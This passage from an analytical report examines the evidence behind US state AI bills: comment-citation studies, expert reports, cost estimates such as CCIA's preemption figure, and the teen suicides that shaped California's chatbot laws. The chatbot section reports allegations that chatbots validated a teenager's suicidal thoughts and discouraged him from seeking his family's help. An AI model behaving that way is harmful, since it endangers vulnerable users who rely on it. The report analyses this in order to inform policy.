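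But Wagner's concern is volume, and the regression removes much of its effect by holding comment length constant. In the same model, doubling a comment's length is associated with 2.4 times as many citations, so a business that writes twice as much as a university can supply roughly as many. Tran and colleagues also excluded reports attached to comments. Companies don't need to cite sources when they describe their own systems, though regulators may find this information the hardest to check. The study gives good reason to doubt that businesses overwhelm agencies with references, but it doesn't resolve Wagner's broader concern about volume.

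Tran and colleagues also argue that industry's low citation count "conflicts deeply" with its calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as a potential delay tactic. They did not check whether the companies making those calls are the ones that cite little. Their categories also don't separate supporters of regulation from opponents, because Anthropic and a16z would both count as business.

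There are other reasons to be cautious about applying the results to frontier AI bills. The dockets cover AI in general, including topics such as copyright. The paper refers to 40 dockets, but its appendix reports a model with 26, and the difference is not explained. Unlike agencies, which must by law consider comments, legislators have no legal duty to consider the letters they receive. Even agencies often acknowledge a comment without acting on it. In Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, cited by Tran and colleagues, about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

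A higher citation count doesn't mean better evidence. Tran and colleagues did not examine why commenters cited a source, so they counted a reference to a sound study the same as one to a bad study or to a study the commenter was attacking.

### Issue advocates and honest brokers

To interpret the counts, Tran and colleagues use a typology from Roger Pielke's 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. An issue advocate backs a particular policy and uses evidence to narrow the choice. An honest broker widens the range of options a decision maker can consider. A science arbiter answers factual questions and leaves the choice to others. Tran and colleagues class businesses and trade associations as issue advocates and civil society groups as honest brokers, and place universities and government bodies closest to science arbiters.

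Citation counts cannot support those labels. Suppose a campaign group cites 50 sources that all favour licensing frontier developers, while a company cites three sources and sets out four ways to regulate those developers. The campaign group is the issue advocate in Pielke's sense, but the counts would make it look like the honest broker. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't record which options a comment endorses, and that heavy self-citation narrows the evidence whoever does it. They still describe the business pattern as "clear evidence" of issue advocacy. To test whether the labels fit, researchers would have to code the policies each comment discusses and note whether it cites anything that weakens its own case.

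The typology is more useful to a legislator questioning a witness. If the witness can describe the best alternative to the policy they favour and say what evidence would make them switch to it, they are acting at least partly as an honest broker, whoever employs them.

### When experts disagree

Few legislators have staff who can judge a technical dispute, and national governments often have the same problem. According to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, a UN scientific panel found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models.

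Eminent AI researchers took opposite sides on SB 1047, so credentials don't settle much. They are more helpful if the legislator asks which field they are in. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* describes how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, sorts its authors by expertise into groups on the physical science, the impacts and the possible responses. A congressional hearing doesn't sort its witnesses this way. Russell's $14 quadrillion figure is a computer scientist's estimate of an economic quantity, and Leach notes that he did not tell the senators how he had arrived at it. Russell's reputation is a reason to listen to him on whether engineers can control an advanced system, but it lends little weight to the estimate. Similarly, a prize for machine learning lends little weight to a prediction about start-ups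 leaving California.

Outsiders can check witnesses' interests more easily than their technical claims, if the witnesses disclose those interests. The IPCC makes its authors declare conflicts of interest at the outset. There is some evidence that interests are related to the quality of sources. Hemmerich and colleagues, as summarised by Tran and colleagues, studied comments on US tobacco rules and found that opponents relied more than supporters on sources that had conflicts of interest or had not been peer reviewed. An interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. A rule against witnesses with past or present industry ties would have excluded 13 of the 21 people in the Senate hearings, including Bengio.

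Legislators' staff may add to the problem by choosing sources that suit their side. Tran and colleagues cite research by Furnas and colleagues on congressional committees and think tanks aligned with the two parties. Of the scientific papers these groups cited, only 5 percent were cited by both sides. One remedy is a report that people on both sides have helped write.

The best-known expert report in this field is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at a 2023 summit. More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, gave guidance on the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and the more sceptical Arvind Narayanan. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and civil society groups reviewed the draft, but the writers decided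 what to include. The report makes no policy recommendations.

The report isn't quite a consensus document, though people often treat it as one. According to its disclaimer, it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual who worked on it. In the paper on NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, Rishi Bommasani distinguishes synthesising evidence, which the report does, from forming a consensus, in which experts deliberate until they agree or can explain why they don't. He knew of no established process for forming a consensus in AI policy. An advocate who quotes a line from the report and says that 100 experts agree with it is claiming too much.

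The UN has since set up a panel that comes closer, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. Maria Ressa, who chairs the panel with Bengio, said its 40 members required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, so a legislator who finds the same conclusion in both reports should not count it as two independent confirmations.

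Requiring consensus can lead an expert panel to understate extreme risks. Critics of the IPCC say that it concentrates on expected outcomes, where scientists can agree on numbers, and so plays down extreme ones. Bommasani notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, the ones frontier AI bills address. A panel on AI may therefore say little about catastrophe because its members could not agree, and readers could wrongly conclude that the risk is low. The IPCC partly addresses this problem by attaching standard terms for likelihood to its findings, describing rival interpretations and publishing comments from dissenting authors and reviewers.

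Experts can also agree on what they don't know. Ressa told reporters that no expert could promise that the most advanced systems would follow instructions. Supporters of legislation can use this to argue that nobody should release a system without such a promise, while opponents can use it to argue that the science is too immature for binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres responded to the report by telling governments, "Do not wait." That was a political judgement about how to act under uncertainty, and a scientist can accept the findings without sharing it.

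Legislators can often make more progress by asking experts exactly where they disagree. Bommasani describes three camps on whether a law should use training compute to decide which models it covers. Some researchers favour such thresholds if lawmakers design them well, others would avoid them, and a third group would combine compute with closer measures of risk. He says regulators can measure training compute reliably, but it may be a poor guide to danger. Data on how people use a released model may be a better guide but harder to obtain. If the witnesses accept both points, legislators can settle much of what remains without technical training, by deciding how many harmless models a law should cover and how many dangerous ones it may miss to keep the rule easy to apply.

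## How are the costs and benefits of AI bills estimated?

Legislators deciding how many models a law should cover have to weigh the cost of covering them against the harm the law might prevent. A cost-benefit analysis expresses both in money. The largest cost estimates, in the hundreds of billions of dollars, come from trade associations that oppose state AI laws. Supporters have published much smaller estimates to show that compliance is cheap. Both sides usually leave out the value of preventing harm, which is the purpose of a frontier AI bill.

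### The parts of an estimate

An analyst has to estimate what developers would do without the law (the baseline), how many firms the law covers, how much compliance costs each firm, what indirect effects follow, and how much harm the law prevents.

The choice of baseline affects a cost estimate most when a second state passes a similar law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), California's and New York's laws have the same scope, apart from a few extra qualifiers in New York's. A developer that has already written a safety framework for California doesn't have to start again for New York, so the RAISE Act adds only the cost of meeting requirements that differ from California's. An analyst who attributed the full cost of a framework to each law would count it twice. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes differences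 that include a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, where California usually allows 15 days, and a new state office that can write further rules.

The same baseline applies to the benefits. In *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, Gounardes and Bores (2025) defended their bill by pointing out that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had volunteered to follow the EU's code of practice. If those companies already take the precautions a bill requires, the bill costs them little, but it also prevents little harm unless they would otherwise have stopped taking those precautions.

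A bill's estimated total cost depends on how many firms must comply, even if the work required of each firm stays the same. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reviews an official assessment of California's new privacy rules, which apply to far more companies than a frontier AI bill does. The state's economists expected a risk assessment to take a business 120 hours at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. They didn't know how many of the 52,326 businesses covered by the state's privacy act would have to do one. The first-year total would be $89 million if a quarter of them did and $354 million if all of them did.

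*Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023) explains that outsiders can hardly estimate a firm's compliance costs because accounting standards don't make companies report them separately unless they are material. Indirect effects, such as a delayed product or a customer who adopts AI later, are harder to estimate, and avoided harm is the hardest because it depends on the probability of something that hasn't happened.

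### What appropriations committees count

California's legislators do get an official fiscal analysis, but its scope is narrower. In CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024), a hearing transcript, committee chair Anna Caballero says that bills go to the suspense file if they cost the General Fund, the state's main account, more than about $100,000 or $150,000.

For SB 53, staff of the Assembly Appropriations Committee (2025) listed these costs:

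- The Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants.
- The Government Operations Agency estimated $2.5 million for a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster.
- The courts, the Labor Commissioner and the University of California faced costs that staff couldn't predict. An hour in a courtroom costs about $1,000.

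The list has no figures for developers' costs or avoided disasters because the committee considers only costs to the state. A bill could therefore cost companies $1 billion and still look cheap to the committee if it cost the state nothing. A bill that cost the state $2 million would go to the suspense file regardless of how much harm it prevented.

Staff based these figures on the bill's July text, not the law that California enacted. The July text still required audits, and it required incident reports to go to the attorney general.

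The method can also make a bill about uses of AI look more expensive than a bill about AI developers, because state agencies use AI but don't train frontier models. StateScoop's *California's high-risk-AI bill projected to costs agencies millions, according to report* describes the fiscal analysis of AB 1018, a bill on AI bias. The State Water Resources Control Board alone said it might have to spend millions of dollars.

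Official analysts sometimes consider how companies would react. In January 2026, California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) and Department of Finance reviewed a proposed ballot initiative that was much stricter than SB 53 and would have created a commission with the power to delay some advances in AI capability. They estimated that it would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, which fees and penalties on the companies would generally cover. They also noted that companies might change their research or investment in California, which would affect tax revenue, but they gave no figure and wrote that whether this would happen "is uncertain".

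### CCIA's $600 billion estimate

The trade association CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) claims that overriding state AI laws would bring the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $39 billion of that would come from cheaper procurement and $561 billion from added tax revenue. The estimate is by CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener. CCIA lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, among others, according to CFO Dive.

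Wagener derives the tax figure from a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon (2025) projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. Wagener applies this to the Congressional Budget Office's GDP forecast of about $44 trillion for that year, which gives $659 billion. He phases the gain in evenly from 2026, which adds up to about $3.2 trillion of extra GDP over ten years. Federal revenue averages 17.3 percent of GDP, and that share of the extra GDP is $561 billion.

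Wagener's arithmetic is right, but he uses the wrong baseline. Arnon compared an economy that has generative AI with one that has no AI, and did not study state laws. Wagener includes the entire gain from AI in his column for GDP with federal preemption and none of it in the column he compares it with. This in effect assumes that state laws would eliminate AI's entire contribution to growth for ten years. In his text, Wagener claims only that "most" of the benefits would come after 2035 without preemption, and he offers no measurement to support even that.

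The result depends almost entirely on the share of AI's gain that Wagener credits to preemption. The table shows this by changing only that share and keeping his procurement figure.

| Share of AI's gain due to preemption | Added tax revenue | Total, with $39 billion in procurement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (CCIA) | $561 billion | $600 billion |
| 50% | $281 billion | $320 billion |
| 20% | $112 billion | $151 billion |
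| 5% | $28 billion | $67 billion |

Halving the adoption effect alone therefore removes $280 billion. The 20 percent row matches an assumption Wagener makes in the procurement half of his estimate, that uniform rules would increase AI adoption among federal contractors by 20 percent. If he had used the same share for the whole economy, his total would have been about $151 billion.

To estimate the procurement savings, Wagener multiplies a 15 percent productivity gain among workers who use AI by the 20 percent increase in adoption, then applies the resulting 3 percent to $1.3 trillion of professional services, which gives $39 billion. This is right if an extra 20 percent of all workers start using AI. If he means 20 percent more users than before, the saving is smaller. Arnon cites a survey in which 26.4 percent of workers used generative AI at work in late 2024. From that starting point,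 20 percent more users would mean about five more workers in every hundred, which would save around $10 billion. Professional firms probably use AI more than the average employer, so on Wagener's other assumptions the true figure is likely to be between $10 billion and $39 billion.

In what Arnon calls a "very preliminary analysis", AI as a whole might reduce federal deficits by $400 billion from 2026 to 2035. CCIA uses Arnon as its source, but its figure for the extra tax revenue from preemption alone is 40 percent higher. The figures may differ partly because extra revenue reduces deficits by less if spending also rises. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings working paper, also models higher interest rates, lower mortality and more defence spending, each of which can increase government spending.

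CCIA defends the estimate as conservative because Penn Wharton's forecast is the lowest of the four it considered. But a cautious forecast of AI's total gain doesn't make the claim about state laws cautious. By CCIA's calculation, a Goldman Sachs forecast implies a gain of $4.5 trillion a year, which suggests a better argument than the one CCIA made. If Goldman Sachs is right, preemption would have to account for only about 15 percent of AI's gain to add $659 billion a year. Someone would still have to show that the share is 15 percent and not 1 percent.

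Six months earlier, in May, Wagener's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (CCIA, 2025) had put the benefit at "up to $269 billion", with $65 billion from procurement and $204 billion from taxes. The total more than doubled in the November version, even though it uses a smaller productivity gain for contractors and a more cautious growth forecast. This is mainly because Wagener let each year's gain build on the last, where he had previously counted the same $120 billion of extra output every year. The new method is better, but it enlarges an error found in both versions, which credit preemption with the full benefit of AI to the economy.

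CCIA's evidence on state AI laws does not show what a frontier AI bill would cost. Its count of 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 uses data from 10 July of that year, before SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law. The costs it describes, such as state-specific product features and barriers between a firm's offices in different states, fall mainly on companies that sell or use AI tools. A law requiring a few developers to publish safety frameworks would affect those companies much less.

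In late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) still reported the figure in coverage of the preemption fight, but warned that it rests on CCIA's own assumptions rather than an independent estimate.

### Cost claims against SB 1047 and later laws

Opponents of SB 1047 gave few numbers. Chamber of Progress wrote that the bill would encourage technology companies to leave California, taking their tax revenue with them, but didn't estimate how many would leave or how much tax they paid. CalChamber warned of "high compliance costs" and said that the bill put tens of millions of dollars in future state tax revenue at risk. It didn't explain how it reached that figure or say whether the loss would be yearly. The amount is plausible, since the departure of one large employer could cost the state that much, but the claim needed evidence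 that a company would leave.

In April 2024, CalChamber (2024) also criticised the bill's penalties, which rose with a model's development cost. Penalties are not compliance costs, because a developer that follows the law doesn't pay them. An analyst should multiply them by the chance of a violation before including them in an estimate. A vague law raises that chance even for careful companies.

Later campaigns against state laws used more elaborate estimates. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, started from a Common Sense Institute study of Colorado's SB 205, a law on discrimination by AI systems. The study projected that the law would leave Colorado with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output by 2030. The Chamber then used an economic model to estimate the effects of applying Colorado's rules nationwide. It found that the country might lose 92,000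 jobs if the rules slowed small firms' investment in AI by 0.17 percent, and as many as 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion if they lowered productivity by 1 percent.

The eightfold gap between the two job figures comes from the assumption put into the model. This kind of model can estimate how a 1 percent fall in productivity would spread through the economy, but not whether a law would cause that fall. Colorado's figures also imply $175,000 of lost output for each lost job, while the national figures imply about $75,000, and Crenshaw and Richards don't explain the difference. SB 205 applies to many ordinary users of AI, so the results are little help in estimating the effects of laws such as SB 53.

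Crenshaw and Richards also imagine a coffee shop owner who hesitates to use AI because of California's privacy rules. The official assessment found that the state's privacy act covers 52,326 businesses, while the Chamber counts 29.2 million small businesses outside California alone, so the rules can cover few coffee shops.

Rinehart's ten-year totals for the same privacy rules are too high, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. Rinehart, who works at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favours free markets, puts the present value of the risk assessments' cost at $4 billion to $7 billion. His own inputs are $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year, which add up to less than $0.8 billion over ten years, even before discounting. His total for the rules on automated decisions, $18 billion to $28 billion, is too high by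 a similar factor. Advocates might well quote these totals, so they need correcting.

### Compliance cost as a share of training cost

Per-company figures are more useful for frontier developers. In 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies with very large models or computing clusters report to it every quarter. The bureau estimated that this would take 5,000 hours of work a year in total for between zero and 15 companies, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. The US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association all replied that this was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company.

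The trade associations may be right, because official estimates of paperwork are often poor. Rinehart cites a 2018 review in which the Government Accountability Office found one federal estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. So an official figure is unreliable, but that doesn't show whether it is too high or too low.

Rinehart also asked three chatbots to estimate the compliance hours as if they were compliance officers. For the BIS rule, Claude estimated 1,140 hours in the first year, Grok 380 and ChatGPT 280. ChatGPT's estimate is below the official figure and Grok's is close to it, yet Rinehart concludes that the chatbots "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" than official sources. The rule never took effect, so the chatbots had no record of what companies spent on it, and their estimates are not independent because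 they were trained on much the same text. Rinehart himself treats the results as a rough check.

AEI's *Why New York's new AI legislation is problematic* uses the same approach to estimate that complying with the RAISE Act would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each year after that. The article warns legislators against dismissing compliance costs, but its first-year estimate is roughly one full-time employee's work at a company that spends at least tens of millions of dollars on a single model.

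On the other side, the think tank The Future Society wanted strict rules for general-purpose models in the EU AI Act. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with the toughest version then under negotiation would cost between 0.07 and 1.34 percent of the investment in a model. The think tank assumed five extra staff for about three to five months, an outside evaluation, and documentation costs taken from the EU's own impact assessment. The total was about €0.8 million for the smallest model considered and €1.4 million for the largest.

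The table compares these figures with a training cost of $100 million, the minimum in SB 1047. It values each hour at $100.61, the rate that California's economists used for lawyers, and converts euros to dollars at a rate of one to one.

| Estimate | Direct cost | Share of $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| BIS rule, official (333 hours) | $34,000 | 0.03% |
| BIS rule, Claude (1,140 hours) | $115,000 | 0.1% |
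| BIS rule, payments executive | $570,000–$815,500 | 0.6–0.8% |
| RAISE Act, AEI (1,070–2,810 hours) | $108,000–$283,000 | 0.1–0.3% |
| Strict EU draft, largest model | €1.4 million | 1.4% |

Opponents and supporters of regulation thus estimate direct costs of the same order of magnitude. Outside specialists would charge more, but even at $395 an hour, the highest rate Rinehart considers, AEI's upper figure comes to $1.1 million.

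The share of spending that goes to compliance is also likely to fall, because much of the compliance work doesn't grow with the size of the model. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of training the largest models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for training programmes in 2026. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, write that future AI systems could do many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. This is a forecast, but the developers covered by frontier AI laws would be the first to have those systems.

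Fixed costs hurt small firms more than large ones. In a worked example in *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization*, raising fixed costs from 200,000 to 600,000 increases a small firm's total compliance costs from 15 to 35 percent of revenue, and those of a firm ten times larger from 6 to 8 percent. Opponents would have a strong case if frontier AI bills covered such small firms, but the heaviest duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act fall only on developers for whom $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of revenue. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that the few developers able to train frontier models can also afford to prove them safe.

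The Future Society's percentages look too low because it divided compliance costs by the full price of the chips and other hardware, which a developer can reuse for later models. For GPT-4, it compared about €1 million in compliance costs with an investment of €457 million, or 0.22 percent. If it had counted only GPT-4's share of the hardware's use, the figure might have been 1 percent or more. That is still small, so the correction would not be enough to support the opponents' case.

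A bigger problem is that they recommend stricter rules "with great confidence that this would not hinder innovation", based on what they elsewhere call back-of-the-envelope calculations. Estimates of salaries and evaluation fees can't support that conclusion. If a developer postpones a release by three months because it is unsure what a court will accept, the lost sales could be many times larger than the whole compliance budget. Supporters who quote only the direct-cost share leave out the cost that opponents worry about most, just as CCIA leaves out the harm that a law might prevent.

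### A break-even example

When people can't agree on a rule's benefits, an analyst can calculate how much the rule would have to reduce the yearly chance of a disaster to cover its cost. This reduction equals the rule's yearly cost divided by the loss from the disaster, so it depends heavily on how large a disaster the analyst assumes. The figures in the table are illustrative and don't describe any actual bill.

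| Yearly cost of the rule | To prevent a $1 billion loss | To prevent a $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 0.5 points | 0.005 points |
| $50 million | 5 points | 0.05 points |
| $500 million | 50 points | 0.5 points |

A cost of $50 million is fairly high for a disclosure law. If fifteen developers each spent $1.4 million, their total would be $21 million, leaving more than half of the $50 million for the state's costs and indirect effects. If the worst outcome is a $1 billion loss, the law has to lower its yearly chance by 5 percentage points to break even, so the chance must be at least 5 percent without the law. For a $100 billion loss, a cut of 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000, is enough.

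The $1 billion in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is a minimum. The *Guide to the RAISE Act*, which describes an earlier version of New York's law, gives thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If each life is valued at $10 million, 100 deaths also amount to a $1 billion loss. At that value, a disaster that killed 10,000 people would be a $100 billion loss, excluding property damage.

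Suppose two analysts agree that a rule would cost $50 million a year, that a disaster would cost $100 billion, and that the rule would prevent one such disaster in ten. They disagree only about the yearly chance of the disaster, for which there is no track record. One puts it at 1 percent, which makes the rule worth $100 million a year, twice its cost. The other puts it at one in 100,000, which makes the rule worth $100,000 a year, or 1/500 of its cost.

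Supporters can reply that both numbers are guesses. If lawmakers see even a one-in-ten chance that the first analyst is right, the rule's expected benefit is about $10 million a year, which would justify a cost of $5 million. Supporters can also argue that $100 billion may be far too low for a pandemic.

Opponents can reply that this reasoning would justify almost any rule if the imagined loss were large enough. They can also dispute the assumption that the rule would prevent one disaster in ten. Publishing a safety framework might not change how a developer behaves, in which case the size of the loss is irrelevant. Supporters of SB 53 can answer that the law also produces information for later rules, but it is even harder to put a dollar value on that benefit.

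Opponents can also arrive at a large cost by taking a small fraction of a large number. CCIA calculates that AI will add $659 billion to GDP in 2035. A rule that reduced that gain by 0.1 percent would cost the economy about $660 million that year, 13 times the $50 million in the example. Nobody has shown whether a disclosure law for a few developers would have such an effect.

But researchers can study that question sooner than the chance of a catastrophe. They can compare when developers release models in California and elsewhere, where they invest, and how fast businesses adopt AI, before and after SB 53 took effect. These comparisons would be rough because there are so few developers and so much else is changing at once. They would probably still reveal a delay of several months, but no legislature could wait long enough for data to show a fall in the yearly chance of a disaster from 1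 percent to 0.9 percent.

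## What do personal stories and AI incidents add?

Parents whose children died after long exchanges with a chatbot can describe a harm that has already happened, whereas anyone analyzing the costs and benefits of a frontier AI bill has to guess at the harm it would prevent. In California, these parents and their supporters have mostly sought laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend, a partner or a therapist. Companion chatbot bills differ from frontier AI bills because they apply to anyone who offers such a chatbot, whatever the size of the model behind it, and address harm to one user at a time. But many of the same trade associations lobbied on both kinds of bill, and the same governor decided whether to sign them.

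### Does one victim persuade more than many?

The "identifiable victim effect" is a tendency to do more for one particular person than for anonymous people in the same need. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a victim or helping the victim*, found this effect even when people knew nothing personal about the victim. In their laboratory study, participants were more willing to compensate people who lost money when those people had already been chosen than when they had yet to be chosen.

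The usual explanation for why people give more to identified victims than to victims described only by statistics is that they decide whom to help by feeling, and a particular person evokes more sympathy than a number. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) taught donors about this inconsistency. The donors gave less to identified victims and no more to statistical ones, so giving fell overall.

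The effect has a poor replication record. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt, by Maier and colleagues, to repeat the 2007 study. They found no effect, and given their margin of error, identification could explain at most about 0.3 percent of the variation in responses. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis of 41 results had already found only a weak effect. Maier and colleagues reanalysed those experiments and found signs of publication bias and an average effect of practically zero.

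Advocates therefore have little basis for claiming that one victim's story persuades people more than a statistic does. But these experiments mostly vary how researchers describe a victim to potential donors. A parent at a hearing can also report what a product did and answer questions about it, and legislators may find it hard to vote no in front of her. The experiments don't test any of that. In Schiff and Schiff's emails about AI, stories and expert information did about equally well.

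### How two deaths reached legislators

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents' lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that a US Senate committee heard in September 2025 from parents who linked their children's deaths to chatbots.

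The stories also reached California legislators in writing. Senator Steve Padilla, SB 243's author, wrote to every member of the legislature after learning of Adam's death, according to a California State Senate press release. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), a staff analysis of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's stricter bill, reprints parts of both boys' last conversations with the chatbots.

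Those transcripts are better evidence than a family's belief that a chatbot was to blame, because they show what the chatbot wrote. However, staff took Adam's transcript from his parents' complaint, so it includes only what one side selected from months of messages. The transcripts also can't show what either boy would have done without the chatbot. Roughly half of American teenagers use companion chatbots, so some who die by suicide will have been users even if chatbots had no effect on the suicide rate. To estimate that effect, researchers would need to compare similar teenagers who do and don't use chatbots.

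Supporters added figures on how many children were exposed. Common Sense Media, the advocacy group that sponsored AB 1064, wrote that nearly three quarters of teenagers had tried AI companions and that over half used them regularly. A year later, staff of the same Assembly committee cited a much lower figure from Minnesota's attorney general, who said 24 percent used them at least weekly. The two sources may define "companion" or "regularly" differently, but a legislator who saw only the first would think regular use was far more common.

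### AB 1064 and SB 243

| Bill | Main requirements | Position of industry groups | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1064 (2025) | No companion chatbot for minors unless it is "not foreseeably capable" of listed harms, such as encouraging self-harm | Opposed | Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 |
| SB 243 (2025) | A protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts; reminders to known minors that they are talking to AI | Divided after amendments | Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025 |
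| SB 1119 (2026), July text | Risk assessments, independent audits and default time limits for children | Mostly opposed unless amended | On Newsom's desk in early September 2026 |

In its statement against AB 1064, a coalition led by CCIA did not dispute the deaths but gave its own hypothetical examples involving children, such as a seven-year-old asking ChatGPT whether Santa is real or a child asking whether a sick parent will die. The coalition wrote that a rule against putting a user's beliefs ahead of accuracy could force a cold, factual reply. It also warned that students would lose tutors and translation tools. The American Innovators Network, a start-up group led by Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, ran advertisements saying that the bill would "hurt classrooms".

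The coalition was right that the bill reached general-purpose chatbots. Staff said so too, since the bill was meant to cover the version of ChatGPT that Adam used. But the definition applied only to a chatbot that remembered the user, asked unprompted emotional questions and kept up a personal dialogue, so it would have excluded many translation tools. The coalition's claim that nobody could separate these features from the underlying model is also doubtful, because in September 2025 OpenAI announced that parents would be able to turn off ChatGPT's memory for teenagers.

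Opponents had a better argument about the standard of proof. A chatbot can produce an almost unlimited range of replies, so no developer could show that harmful ones were unforeseeable, and a cautious company might well have barred minors. Newsom adopted this argument in his veto message, where he called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent" but wrote that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors.

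SB 243 survived because Padilla weakened it, dropping third-party audits and exempting products such as video games and smart speakers. Common Sense Media and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics then withdrew their support, and the pediatricians warned of an "empty gesture". Some trade associations that had opposed the bill came to prefer it to AB 1064. Padilla replied that without the governor's signature there would be no protections at all. Two people briefed on the talks told Lima-Strong that Padilla had made the late amendments in consultation with Newsom's office.

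The deaths probably helped get a law passed, but they did not determine how strict it would be. When he signed SB 243, Newsom spoke of "truly horrific and tragic examples" of harm to young people (Fortune, 2025). Tech Policy Press reports that Bauer-Kahan, who also cited bereaved families, said she was "sorely disappointed" that he had sided with "Big Tech".

Bauer-Kahan also said the outcry over the deaths moved AB 1064 through the legislature with votes from both parties. The roll calls are consistent with her account but don't prove it. The Assembly first passed the bill 59 to 12 and approved the final version 60 to 8, with three Republicans switching from no to yes. The Raine lawsuit was filed between those votes, but the Senate also narrowed the bill considerably in that period.

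### Who speaks for parents?

After the veto, Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure to do much of what AB 1064 would have done. In December 2025 OpenAI proposed a rival measure that largely repeated existing law. Under both measures, the one with more "yes" votes would win. Critics called OpenAI's move manipulative and said it was meant to block stronger protections for children, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026).

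In January 2026 the two organisations merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It included age estimation, independent audits and a ban on advertising aimed at children, but left out Common Sense Media's proposed ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. The alliance surprised many people because OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, as KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* points out. OpenAI pledged at least $10 million to the campaign. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that "parents know best" and needed tools to help their children use AI safely, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Common Sense Media back AI safety ballot*.

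Other child-safety groups objected, and the sponsors put the measure on hold. In March the privacy group EPIC (2026) joined a coalition asking OpenAI to withdraw it. EPIC said that the protections were too narrow, that the measure limited families' ability to sue, and that companies should not write their own rules. By then at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations, so the company had a direct stake in the provisions on lawsuits.

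OpenAI then funded a new group, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which asked child-safety organisations to endorse a list of policies. The coalition's website and its emails to those organisations did not mention OpenAI, its only funder, according to a *San Francisco Standard* investigation summarised in Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. One nonprofit leader called the emails "pretty misleading". Futurism's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* reports that at least two organisations withdrew. Both articles rely on the *Standard*, so neither independently confirms its findings.

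OpenAI did not respond to Gizmodo before publication. In its defence, it had publicly backed the ballot measure of almost the same name since January. But legislators valued the groups' endorsements because the groups seemed independent, and the groups could not judge the request properly without knowing who was paying for it. Futurism is less convincing when it says that the coalition was meant to win over federal regulators and prevent state laws, since the policies the coalition promoted closely resembled a California proposal. OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026), published in June, says that safety should not fall mainly on parents and that companies should build in safeguards by default. That policy position does not answer the complaint about disclosure.

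### Where the stories meet frontier AI bills

Newsom had promised to work on a new chatbot bill in 2026, and Padilla's SB 1119 was one result. Supporters call it "Adam's Law", according to the Daily Journal's *Newsom faces final decisions on AI, social media bills* (2026). The Senate passed it 39 to 0, and LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) shows that the Assembly passed it on 31 August.

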